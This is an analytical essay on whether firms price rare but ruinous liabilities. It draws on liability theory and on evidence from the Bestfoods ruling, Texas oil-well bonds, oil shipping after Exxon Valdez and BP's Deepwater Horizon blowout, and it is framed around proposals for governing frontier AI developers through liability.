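# How firms respond to rare but ruinous liability: evidence from oil, asbestos, chemicals and nuclear power, and what it suggests for frontier AI

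## What would it mean for a firm to price a remote liability?

Firms that drill for oil, make chemicals, run nuclear reactors or train advanced artificial intelligence can cause accidents that cost more than the firms are worth. The law generally makes a firm pay for at least some of the harm it does to others, so each of these firms has a small chance of owing a ruinous sum. Tail liability is the damages a firm would owe for a very unlikely, very large harm. Scholars of law and economics have long asked whether it changes what a firm does today. The question has lately come up again about the developers of frontier AI (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), because some proposals for governing them rely on lawsuits and insurance to do some of what regulation would otherwise do.

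A firm prices a liability when the expected cost of future damages changes its present decisions about safety, the scale of a dangerous activity, or whether to release a product. A firm can know of a risk and describe it to shareholders every year without pricing it, if it makes the same decisions it would have made otherwise.

### The legal background

Civil liability is the duty to compensate people one has harmed, and damages are the money owed. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the two basic rules. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require, a standard called due care. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

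Limited liability and insolvency law also determine how much of the debt creditors collect. Under limited liability, shareholders, including a parent company, lose only what they invested, so victims of a ruined subsidiary ordinarily cannot collect from the parent's other businesses. When a firm is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it can pay, its creditors, including strangers it injured, divide what is left, and much of the debt goes unpaid. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few reachable assets to pay what it may owe, and even a very large firm can be judgment-proof if the accident is large enough.

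### How liability is supposed to work

In the standard model, a firm decides only how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The socially best level of spending, x*, minimizes the total of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h. Below x*, another dollar spent on care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for both care and harm, so its total cost is the same as society's and it chooses x*. Under negligence, if the courts set due care at x*, the firm also chooses x*, because that much care already frees it from liability and any less would leave it liable for the full harm.

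Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of the activity the firm undertakes. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care pays for its precautions but not for the harm that still occurs, so it does too much of the dangerous activity. Strict liability corrects this by making the firm pay for that harm too. It is also easier for courts to apply, because they need to observe only the harm, whereas under negligence they must work out x* and compare the firm's actual care with it.

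Liability matters more when an accident hurts strangers than when it hurts customers. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer. Shavell (2005), in a longer survey also titled *Liability for Accidents*, shows that when customers are perfectly informed, firms take the right level of care even without liability. Strangers cannot apply this pressure because, like a town downwind of a chemical plant, they buy nothing from the firm and cannot bargain with it over safety.

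The model also assumes that the injurer always pays. If victims succeed only with probability q, the firm's expected liability falls in proportion, and courts would have to multiply damages by 1/q to restore it. A US primer, *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, describes a bolt-maker whose defective bolts go unrecognised in four out of five accidents. Its incentives are too weak unless it expects to pay five times the damage when someone does recognise the defect.

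### The judgment-proof problem

Multiplying damages does not help once the firm has run out of money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that an injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment exactly as it would a $30,000 one, since $30,000 is all it can lose. His example for firms is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety. Under strict liability, an injurer whose assets are below a certain level takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

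The whole argument fits into one formula. The yearly payment that a firm should expect to make is

**p × q × d × min(L, A)**

where p is the yearly probability of the accident, q the chance that victims win, d the discount for delay (a dollar due in ten years costs less than a dollar today), L the harm, and A the assets that victims can reach. The term min(L, A) is whichever of the two is smaller. Dividing by the expected harm, p × L, gives the share of harm priced:

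**q × d × min(L, A) / L**

The share does not depend on p, so rarity alone does not shrink it. A firm with enough assets to cover the harm, facing prompt and reliable courts, would price a one-in-a-million harm in full. Limited assets, weak proof and slow courts shrink the share. The firm's decision-makers may also shrink it if they underestimate p or expect to leave before the firm has to pay.

A firm with assets of $10bn might face a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100bn of harm. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50m a year to society (1/2,000 of $100bn), but only $5m to the firm (1/2,000 of $10bn). If the precaution costs $20m a year, it is worth buying for society but not for the shareholders. If victims would win only half the time, its value to the firm falls to $2.5m. If they would also wait ten years for their money, and the firm discounts at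 7% a year, the value falls to about $1.3m, which means the firm prices about 2.5% of the harm.

The same problem distorts the firm's decision whether to run the activity at all. If payment is certain and immediate, the firm deducts $10m a year in expected damages from its profits, but the expected harm is $100m a year. A line of business earning $40m a year therefore looks profitable to the firm, even though it leaves other people bearing $90m a year of expected harm.

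Firms have even less incentive to take precautions that make an accident less severe. A containment system that would cut the harm from $100bn to $50bn is again worth $50m a year to society, but it is worth nothing to the firm, because either sum would take everything the firm has.

Negligence softens the problem, as Shavell also showed. Suppose that the courts would treat the risk-halving precaution as due care. Adopting it then frees the firm from its whole expected payment of $10m, where under strict liability it only cuts that payment in half, so the firm will spend up to $10m on it instead of $5m. (This relies on courts knowing which precautions to demand, which is a lot to ask with a new technology.)

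Accidents vary in size, so *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) averages min(L, A) over the whole range of possible harms. A loss smaller than the firm's value counts in full, and a larger one counts only up to that value. The same company can therefore price its routine spills correctly and its catastrophes hardly at all, which makes a good record on spills poor evidence about its catastrophe risk.

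### Does the threat of ruin make firms more careful?

In 1990 the economist Randolph Beard objected that a firm close to ruin gets care at a discount, because it would lose the money anyway if an accident happened, and that such a firm might even take too much care. Van ’t Veld and colleagues reply that this result requires owners to leave spare cash in the firm, exposed to loss, when they could pay it out to themselves as dividends. Even without that reply, the objection is weak for tail liability, because if the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the discount on a dollar of care is a tenth of a cent.

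A more serious challenge comes from a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout (2025) describes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. In Shavell's model, an injurer can lose only what it owns today. But when a firm fails, its owners also lose the profits it would have gone on to earn, which gives them a reason to keep it in business that the simple formula leaves out. Suppose the firm in the example has $10bn of assets and expects future profits worth $30bn today. An accident that destroys it would cost its owners $40bn, so halving the risk is worth $20m a year to them, four times the earlier figure.

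But firms also fail because of poor financial results, and care costs money. If spending on the precaution raised the yearly chance of ordinary business failure by the same 1 in 2,000, the owners would gain nothing. Evans and Gilpatric find that when accidents are the main danger to survival, care can exceed the judgment-proof prediction and even the level a fully solvent firm would choose. Care falls below the judgment-proof prediction when poor profits are the main danger, because the two distortions add together. The basic model assumes that profits cluster around a single likely level. Evans and Gilpatric acknowledge that this may not fit a firm betting on the success or failure of one major launch, and that in such cases extra assets can raise care over one range and lower it over another.

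The claim that care can overshoot seems also to require that something stops owners from raising the money to pay a judgment. In the model of van ’t Veld and colleagues, owners put in cash to cover any bill smaller than the market value of the business, so a $15bn judgment costs the owners of a $40bn firm only $15bn. They would lose the whole firm only if they couldn't raise that money. This does happen to firms in trouble, but it is a weaker reason to expect extra care from a firm to which investors are eager to lend.

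The poor-profits half of the theory has better evidence. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 US firms that held water-pollution permits and eventually declared bankruptcy. Their rate of releasing pollutants above permitted limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached. After they filed, compliance returned to its level from well before bankruptcy. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms have more spills when their cash flow is low. In two natural experiments, spills rose after sudden losses of money and fell after windfalls. Both results fit the survival motive, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that firms short of cash put off maintenance because they cannot pay for it. Both also concern pollution far too small to destroy a company by itself.

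### What a firm can do about it

In the standard model, a firm chooses how much care to take and sometimes its scale. Real firms have more options, some of which reduce the expected payment without reducing the expected harm.

| Response | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Care | Lowers the chance of an accident (p) or its size (L) |
| Scale | Less of the activity means fewer or smaller accidents |
| Corporate structure | Lowers the assets that victims can reach (A) |
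| Insurance | Replaces a remote loss with a regular premium |
| Exit | Ends the firm's own future exposure; the activity may continue elsewhere |
| Lobbying | Lowers what the firm can owe, or the victims' chance of winning (q) |
| Nothing | Leaves every term where it was |

Lynn LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* compares the liability system to a poker game in which players who keep their chips out of the pot can still win about as much as those who put them in. On that view, it is puzzling that firms leave any wealth exposed to liability.

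Shipping companies and oil traders behaved much like this in 1990, when the US Oil Pollution Act effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced they would curtail US oil shipments in vessels they owned or managed. Refiners began to refuse legal ownership of oil until it reached their plants, and a Texas trader offered to own the oil in transit and take on the liability for at least ten cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned one ship. Such companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in US trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that interval came before the Act, so the rise cannot all be a response to it, though the announcements are hard to explain otherwise.

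Exit can leave the public worse off than before. According to *Malpractice Laws and Incentives to Shield Assets*, large US nursing-home chains sold many homes in states with heavy litigation to smaller owners, who had fewer assets and little or no insurance. The chains also less often gave the homes they kept a name that tied them to the parent. The homes went on operating, and after each sale there was less for an injured resident to collect. (The researchers were reluctant to infer from this pattern alone that the legal climate had caused it.)

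One response does not fit any row of the table. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied firms whose workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens. The typical firm, especially one with a weak balance sheet, bought large unrelated businesses with strong cash flows. These purchases make the firm more likely to survive the lawsuits, and they may have suited managers whose own fortunes were tied to the firm. They don't help workers already exposed, except perhaps by leaving more money for them to claim.

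### Why the evidence is thin

Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to judge from accident counts whether a law has made them less likely. Suppose a new law halves each firm's yearly risk of an accident from 1 in 1,000, and a researcher watches fifty firms for twenty years. She should expect one accident without the law and half of one with it. She would see no accidents about 37% of the time without the law and 61% of the time with it, so an accident-free record would be only weak evidence that the law worked. Researchers therefore study things they can observe more often, such as small spills, permit violations, share prices or changes of ownership, but applying their findings to catastrophes requires a further argument that the same patterns hold.

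The law also rarely changes one thing at a time. Shavell notes that liability works as an incentive only if injurers have assets close to the harm they might cause. Safety regulation has no such requirement, so governments have most reason to regulate the industries where liability is weakest. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treats the two as complements, since regulators don't know enough to get the rules right on their own. Using both is sensible policy, but it makes the effect of liability hard to measure. After a major accident, legislators rewrite the safety rules and raise the damages, customers and lenders become wary, and managers revise their view of the odds. If the industry then becomes safer, any of these changes could be the reason.

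In *Does Tort Deter?*, van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) examined the main reviews of empirical research on whether liability reduces harmful behaviour. They found conclusive evidence either way in only one field, the liability of company directors to their own shareholders, which is very different from liability for an oil spill. The more persuasive studies use a court ruling or a change in the law that altered how much some firms stood to lose but left their safety rules the same, and compare those firms with others that the change did not affect.

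## Do firms take less care when the law shields their assets?

The US Supreme Court made such a change in 1998 in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The case concerned Superfund, a 1980 law that makes the "owners or operators" of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even if the site closed long ago. A cleanup costs $43m on average, and a large one can bankrupt the company responsible. If a subsidiary polluted the site and cannot pay, the government tries to collect from its parent company.

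Before 1998, a parent company's liability for a subsidiary's pollution depended on where the subsidiary's plant was. Each federal appeals court covers a group of states called a circuit, and the circuits disagreed about what made a parent an operator. Four circuits held a parent liable if it had actually controlled the subsidiary, and three others if it had the power to do so. The remaining four held a parent liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud, which is the ordinary test in company law. In *Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected control as a test. A parent is now liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Choosing the subsidiary's directors or approving its budget is not enough.

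The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in seven circuits and changed little in the other four. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. Plants report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how many pounds of each toxic chemical they released. Using reports from 1994 to 2003, Akey and Appel compared the change in releases at subsidiaries' plants in the seven circuits with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. The sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, and it splits almost evenly between the two groups of circuits. Akey and Appel also compared plants that had the same owner in the same year, so a bad year for the parent cannot explain the results.

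In the five years after the ruling, releases into the ground, which are mostly what Superfund cleans up, rose by 5 to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals. Releases into air and water did not measurably change, and neither did ground releases at plants without a parent company, whose owners gained nothing from the ruling. At plants with publicly traded parents, ground releases rose by about 17%.

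Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the day of the oral arguments, shares of parent companies with many plants in the affected circuits gained roughly 1% relative to those of other parent companies. Those shares did not move when the Court announced its decision, perhaps because investors had already inferred the outcome from the justices' questions.

### Less abatement, the same output

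A plant may pollute more because it takes less care or because it produces more. Akey and Appel found that affected plants took less care. They made fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, such as modifying equipment or improving the conditions of a chemical reaction. The estimated drop ranges from about 15% to 35%, depending on the specification. Measures such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules did not decline.

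Output hardly changed. Plants report how much each process that uses a listed chemical produced compared with the year before, and this ratio rose by less than one percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Because small yearly gains could add up, Akey and Appel also checked cumulative output, and found no detectable change there either. Employment did not grow. This makes sense if firms pay for pollution control mainly through equipment bought up front, because a smaller expected cleanup bill then gives them less reason to buy the equipment without making the next ton of product cheaper to produce.

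If the judgment-proof model is right, the damage should come from financially weak subsidiaries, because a parent benefits from the shield only if its subsidiary cannot pay its own bills. Akey and Appel split the plants by a credit score that reflects how promptly a business pays its suppliers. The increase in pollution and the fall in abatement both came from the half with the worse scores. Many plants in that half were merely slow to pay rather than close to insolvency, since the median plant in the sample paid its suppliers two weeks late. After the ruling, the share of subsidiaries with a high-risk score also rose by about a percentage point, from an average of 4.3%, as one would expect if parents were leaving less money in them. Akey and Appel could not establish that more subsidiaries closed.

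The study has weaknesses, but none seems to invalidate its result. Although it uses half a million plant records, the protection varied only by circuit, and there are only eleven circuits. The result holds when any one circuit is dropped and when the comparison is limited to states that border a state in the other group. More than four-fifths of the records show no ground release, so any percentage estimate is sensitive to the statistical treatment of zeros, although an alternative treatment made no material difference. The ruling may also have changed what the EPA did. Once the agency could no longer collect from the parent, it had less reason to pursue a nearly insolvent subsidiary, so some of the extra pollution may reflect weaker enforcement.

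A parent can also strengthen its protection by placing more companies between its own assets and the danger. Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal studied 7,400 businesses belonging to the 67 largest US chemical groups. Each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, the Strategic Management Society reported in 2024. This is much larger than the *Bestfoods* effect, but the two are not directly comparable. Only 6% of the sites did heavily polluting work, and groups tended to put those sites far down the hierarchy, so the 39% may mostly reflect where companies keep their dirtiest plants rather than any effect of hierarchy on emissions. Parents based in states with strict environmental standards were more likely to put polluting sites far down the hierarchy, while parents in lax states were about as likely to put them near the top as near the bottom. This difference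 is better evidence that parents use structure deliberately, although it is only a correlation.

### Texas makes small drillers post a bond

Texas made the opposite change in 2001, when its legislature passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. If a producer went out of business and left unplugged wells or pollution, the state could claim on the bond. Almost all bonded producers bought their bonds from an insurer. The usual premium was 1 to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, but insurers could charge 10 to 15% or more if a firm was financially weak or had a poor safety record. In an example from Boomhower's 2015 thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, a firm with five wells of average depth might pay $330 a year if insurers thought it safe and $2,475 if they did not.

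Many of these producers had been judgment-proof. Four-fifths of them earned less than about $1m a year. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it had imposed for breaking oil and gas rules, most often because the company had closed and had no assets.

Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and its renewal month depended on when it had first registered. So during the rollout, from March 2002 to February 2003, some firms had a bond while similar firms did not yet need one. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this arbitrary difference in timing to measure how firms responded.

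Many small producers left the industry during the rule's rollout. The rule raised the share of firms leaving that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left during the rollout, compared with 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7% left in each year. In the thesis, an early version of the study, the firms that left had broken environmental rules about 42% more often per well than those that stayed.

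Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that remained produced about 5% less once they had a bond. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output. Firms also sold more of their leases, the parcels of land they have the right to drill. In the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands during the rollout, compared with 9% in the years around it. Boomhower found that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and he suggests that this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

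Environmental outcomes improved as well, by amounts that look almost too good.

| Outcome | Change after the Texas rule |
|---|---|
| Wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection and well-plugging rules, per lease | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

The fall in abandoned wells is the most convincing of these. Before the rule, departing firms left about 16 unplugged wells a month for the state to deal with. Afterwards, they left about three. Nearly all the improvement came from small firms. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that rule violations also fell noticeably among small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones.

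The decline in blowouts, accidents in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, is harder to explain. Blowouts are too rare to compare firms month by month during the rollout, so Boomhower compared the years before the rule with the years after, when other things may have changed too. His thesis also reports that the smallest firms, which together produced a fifth of the state's output, had about 40% of the blowouts before the rule. Ending every blowout at those firms would have cut the total by only about 40%, which is less than either of his estimates. Blowouts must also have fallen at larger firms, for which the bond changed little, so something else probably helped. Boomhower searched the state's other rule changes but found no obvious candidate.

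The size of the bonds is another reason for caution. A producer had to post $2 per foot of well depth, or about $6,600 for an average well, at a time when one official review put the average cost of plugging a Texas well at about $5,600. For a firm with a handful of wells, the bond roughly matched the cost of plugging them. A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a producer could cover up to ten wells with a single $25,000 bond, and even one with hundreds of wells needed no more than $250,000. The rule therefore made firms face the cost of plugging their wells but very little of the cost of a bad blowout, except through whatever insurers demanded before agreeing to cover them.

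### Old wells move to weaker owners

The Texas rule moved production towards stronger firms, but wells tend to pass to weaker firms as they age. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operator in a typical year, and wells with little revenue left were especially likely to pass to small, low-value firms.

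A well needs to be plugged once it stops producing. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than wells that had not. Wells that a large firm sold to a small one were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that stayed with a large firm.

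Small firms often have lower running costs and can keep an old well profitable for longer, which is an innocent explanation for some of these sales. Wells sold to them were more likely to remain in production. But this does not explain why the wells that had already stopped producing stayed unplugged. The sale itself may not account for the whole gap, because sellers may choose to sell the wells that would be hardest to plug. Still, the gap is what one would expect if large firms were selling their cleanup costs to buyers who would never pay them.

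Bonds could discourage such sales if they were large enough. Plugging a well now typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so a bond at the 2001 law's rate would cover at most a third of the cost for a well of average depth. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes companies that see little reason to plug a well to recover a tiny bond and go bankrupt instead. Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025) reported on a bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, that would make oil companies more responsible for inactive wells.

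### What bankruptcy leaves to collect

A legal shield is worth more to a firm if bankruptcy can cancel its cleanup duties, and researchers disagree about how often it does. Akey and Appel, citing Ohlrogge, write that environmental debts rank about level with a company's junior debt. Bankruptcy can cancel these debts, particularly when they belong to a single subsidiary that has failed. By contrast, IEEFA's *Cleaned Out*, a primer for investors in energy companies, states that oil companies remain responsible for plugging wells and cleaning up contamination after bankruptcy, and that these duties have high priority. *An "inescapable obligation"*, a study of the more than 350 North American oil and gas companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2015 and September 2019, concludes that laws requiring firms to plug their wells often become ineffective in bankruptcy.

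The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because only a company that stays in business can perform a duty that survives bankruptcy. Texas law ranks the state's claim for cleanup costs ahead of even secured lenders, yet the state still ends up plugging abandoned wells, because priority is worth little when a company has no assets left. Large companies can also leave cleanup costs unpaid. The EPA brought Superfund claims of $4.8bn against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6bn against Asarco and $2.1bn against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of what it had claimed.

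The law can instead make a firm's owners liable for its debts. Before the 1930s, many shareholders in US banks had double liability, which meant that if the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe its creditors a further payment. Economists including Richard Grossman and a team led by Felipe Aldunate have used these rules to study how shareholders' liability affects risk-taking and bank failure. Banks are an imperfect guide to polluters, though, because depositors can withdraw their money when they get nervous, an option that a polluter's neighbours don't have.

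### Does liability push danger into small firms?

If small firms can escape large judgments, large firms have a reason to hand them the dangerous work. In 1990 Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that the wish to evade liability had raised the number of small corporations in the US by roughly 20%. They studied hazards that may cause illness long after exposure, such as workplace carcinogens, and argued that large firms had closed their hazardous processes and hired small firms to do the work.

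Ringleb and Wiggins used a weaker method than the later studies did. They compared industries with one another at a time when courts were enforcing liability more aggressively. As Boomhower objects, dangerous industries differ from safe ones in many ways, and any of these differences might have favoured small firms at the time. But his own results support part of their claim. When Texas made it harder to escape liability, small firms left the industry and their production moved to larger ones, which suggests that some of the small firms had stayed in business because they could escape liability.

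Oil shipping did not follow the same pattern. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska, and the Oil Pollution Act and new state laws followed. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that after these laws the major oil companies were carrying more of their crude oil in US waters than before the spill, both in absolute terms and as a share of the total. This ran against predictions that they would leave the trade to weak operators with old ships, which the announcements by Shell and Elf Aquitaine had seemed to support.

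Brooks explains why with a numerical example. An oil company must decide whether to ship its own oil or hire a carrier. The voyage is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing if there is an accident, which causes 1,000 in damage. A careless voyage costs 2 in precautions and has a 2% chance of an accident, while a careful one costs 10 and has a 1% chance. The oil company could pay the full 1,000, but the carrier has only 500.

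If the oil company ships with care, it expects to make 99 − 10 − 10 = 79, where the last 10 is 1% of the damage. If it ships carelessly, it expects to make only 76. But a careless carrier could make the voyage instead, and because that carrier can pay only half the damage, the two firms together would expect to make 98 − 2 − 10 = 86. So the company hires the carrier, and the chance of an accident doubles.

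The calculation changes if courts sometimes make the oil company pay what the carrier cannot, which is called vicarious liability. If *v* is the probability that they do, the expected profits are as follows.

| Who ships the oil, and how | Profit if an accident does 1,000 of damage | Profit if it does 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil company, carelessly | 76 | 56 |
| Oil company, carefully | 79 | 69 |
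| Carrier, carelessly | 86 − 10*v* | 86 − 30*v* |
| Carrier, carefully | 84 − 5*v* | 84 − 15*v* |

When *v* is high enough, the oil company would like the carrier to take care. But it cannot observe how careful the carrier is, and in this example it cannot profitably pay the carrier enough to make care worthwhile. It must therefore choose between making the voyage carefully itself and hiring a carrier that will be careless. Hiring the carrier is the better choice only if *v* is below 70% when damage is 1,000, or below about 57% when damage is 2,000.

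Larger damages can therefore make firms either more or less inclined to contract out dangerous work. When the damage doubles, the gain from hiring the carrier changes from 7 − 10*v* to 17 − 30*v*, which is an increase if *v* is below one half and a decrease if it is above. A company that is confident of escaping liability has more reason than before to hand over the work, but one that expects the courts to hold it liable anyway has more reason to do the work itself and do it well.

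This may explain how both accounts can be right. Everyone can see an oil spill, and it is usually easy to find out whose oil it was. When a worker develops cancer twenty years after an exposure, the small employer may have vanished, and the large firm that once hired that employer is much harder to blame. The shipping evidence is also confounded, because lawmakers tightened safety oversight when they raised liability, and the oil companies may have been responding to both. *Bestfoods* also fits the model. The ruling in effect lowered *v* for a parent deciding how much care its subsidiary should take, and care fell.

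### From steady pollution to a single disaster

Most of this evidence concerns routine harm. Chemical plants release waste every year, and every well eventually needs plugging, so managers deal with these costs repeatedly and know roughly how large they are. They might think much less about what the firm would owe for an accident it has never had.

The *Bestfoods* results hint that a liability shield mainly affects firms already involved in cleanups. Of the listed parent companies Akey and Appel examined, 48% told shareholders in 1997 that they were involved in one. Pollution rose at these companies' plants after the ruling, while the change at the other companies' plants was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Akey and Appel suggest that firms with cleanup debts are closer to default and have less cash, but caution that the two groups also differed in other ways. Alternatively, managers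 may respond to a liability only after they have had to pay for one. In that case, shielding firms from a disaster that nobody in their industry has yet caused might change very little, because managers were not taking that risk into account anyway.

For a firm that does take such a disaster into account, the shield should matter far more than it does for ordinary pollution. Suppose a subsidiary is worth $100m and its parent has another $10bn. A $43m cleanup costs the group $43m whether or not the law protects the parent. A $5bn accident would cost the group $5bn without the protection and $100m with it, so the shield removes 98% of the incentive that liability gives the group to prevent the accident. A 5 to 9% rise in everyday pollution is therefore weak evidence of how much less care a firm would take when the shield removes that much liability.

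Disasters also harm firms beyond the damages they must pay. An explosion destroys the firm's own plant, kills its workers and may end its right to operate, while a little more waste in a landfill does none of this. A parent company fully shielded from liability would still have these reasons to prevent an explosion. Some of the spending that fell after *Bestfoods* may also have had no effect on the risk of explosions, since equipment that reduces waste does not necessarily make a plant less likely to blow up.

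Blowouts are the closest thing to a disaster in the Texas data, and even they are fairly common. The state's database lists 533 between 1990 and early 2014, or about 22 a year. The evidence on accidents large enough to ruin a major company comes mainly from the histories of particular firms and industries.

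## What did oil companies do before and after the Deepwater Horizon blowout?

In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the rig above it, the *Deepwater Horizon*, exploded and sank. Eleven workers died. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days, according to the *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A* from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leases the US seabed to drillers. Unlike many of the small Texas drillers, BP had enough money to pay for the harm it did, and it did pay, even though the spill was the largest accidental one in history. The accident is therefore a good test of whether being able to pay for harm makes a firm careful.

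### What BP owed and what it paid

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, companies that hold an offshore lease must pay to clean up a spill and compensate others for the damage, such as lost fishing income. Liability is strict. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* explains that it is also joint and several, so when companies share a lease, any one of them may have to pay the whole sum.

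In 2010 the Oil Pollution Act capped damages from an offshore well at $75m per spill but did not cap cleanup costs. A public trust fund, drawing on a tax of eight cents a barrel, would pay claims above the cap, up to $1bn per spill, according to Holland & Knight's *Partner Vincent Foley Provides Congressional Testimony on Oil Pollution Liability* (2010). The cap did not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the accident, or if the company failed to report the spill or cooperate. States could also impose their own liability. Bad blowouts seldom happen without someone breaking a drilling rule, so a large company had little reason to count on the cap.

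BP did not use the legal limit on its liability. In June 2010 it agreed to set aside $20bn for claims, and later that year it formally waived the limit. It would probably have lost the protection anyway, because a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent.

In early 2011 BP estimated that the spill would cost it about $41bn (Ramseur, 2011, *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*). By 2018 it had recorded about $65bn in pre-tax charges. The largest part was a $20.8bn settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states, which included a $5.5bn water-pollution penalty. BP also paid $4bn to settle criminal charges. The company survived, but its shares lost more than half their value by late June 2010, and it suspended its dividend and sold assets to raise cash.

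Other companies paid much less than BP. Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well, paid BP $4bn, and MOEX, which owned a tenth, paid about $1.1bn. Transocean, which owned the rig and employed most of its crew, paid the government $1.4bn. Halliburton, which had cemented the well, agreed to pay claimants about $1.1bn. BP's contract with Transocean made BP cover most claims for oil from the well, so Transocean bore only a small part of the cost, even though its crew made some of the critical choices.

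BP itself, though, had few of the usual reasons to discount a liability. It could pay, everyone knew the oil was BP's, and claimants began to receive money within weeks.

### Nine decisions on the well

By mid-April 2010 the Macondo well had been drilled, and BP wanted to seal it so that the rig could leave. The crew lowered a steel pipe, called casing, to the bottom and pumped cement around it to keep oil and gas out. Heavy drilling mud held the pressure down while the cement set and the crew tested it. The cement failed, but men on the rig misread the pressure test that should have revealed this. The crew then replaced much of the mud with lighter seawater, which let oil and gas rush up the well.

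President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to investigate. In *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (2011), the commission listed nine decisions that had raised the risk of a blowout, each of which had a less risky alternative.

| Decision | Who made it | Did it save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers (devices that keep the casing in the middle of the hole) of the preferred design | BP, onshore | Yes |
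| Not waiting for the results of cement tests, or not redesigning the cement | Halliburton, perhaps with BP | Yes |
| Not surveying the finished cement with instruments | BP, onshore | Yes |
| Using materials meant for plugging cracks as a fluid to separate mud from seawater, which avoided having to dispose of them | BP, onshore | Yes |
| Removing mud from the pipe up to the rig before setting a second cement plug | BP, onshore | Unclear |
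| Planning to set that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | BP, onshore, with the regulator's approval | Unclear |
| Adding no further physical barriers | BP, onshore | Yes |
| Not investigating further after a troubling pressure test | BP, perhaps with Transocean, on the rig | Yes |
| Bypassing the tanks that help a crew notice a leak, and doing other jobs at the same time | Transocean, perhaps with BP, on the rig | Yes |

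The choice about centralizers is the best documented. BP's original designs called for 16 or more, but its supplier had only six of the preferred type. When a Halliburton engineer's simulations suggested that six were too few, a BP manager had 15 more flown out. John Guide, who led the well team, objected that they would take ten hours to install. He also worried that their separate collars might slip off and jam the casing, as had happened on another well a few days earlier, and the crew used only six.

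One BP engineer wrote to another that they would "probably be fine" and that Guide was "right on the risk/reward equation". This is the closest anyone in the published record comes to weighing the cost of an accident against the cost of preventing it, and nobody seems to have put a number on either. The National Commission found no sign that anyone had formally compared the risks of the available options in any of the nine cases.

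Four months earlier, a similar near-miss on a Transocean rig in the North Sea had cost 11.2 days of work and more than £5m, or roughly $700,000 a day. At that rate, ten hours would cost about $300,000. Saving that much is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a $41bn blowout by less than about 1 in 140,000. If BP had expected to lose only $75m in capped damages, the threshold would have been 1 in 250.

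No engineer can measure a difference in risk of 1 in 140,000. A company that took the full liability seriously would therefore need a rule that staff take the safer option unless someone can show that the cheaper one is just as safe. The Commission recommended such a rule and added that, if BP had one, the Macondo team did not appear to have followed it.

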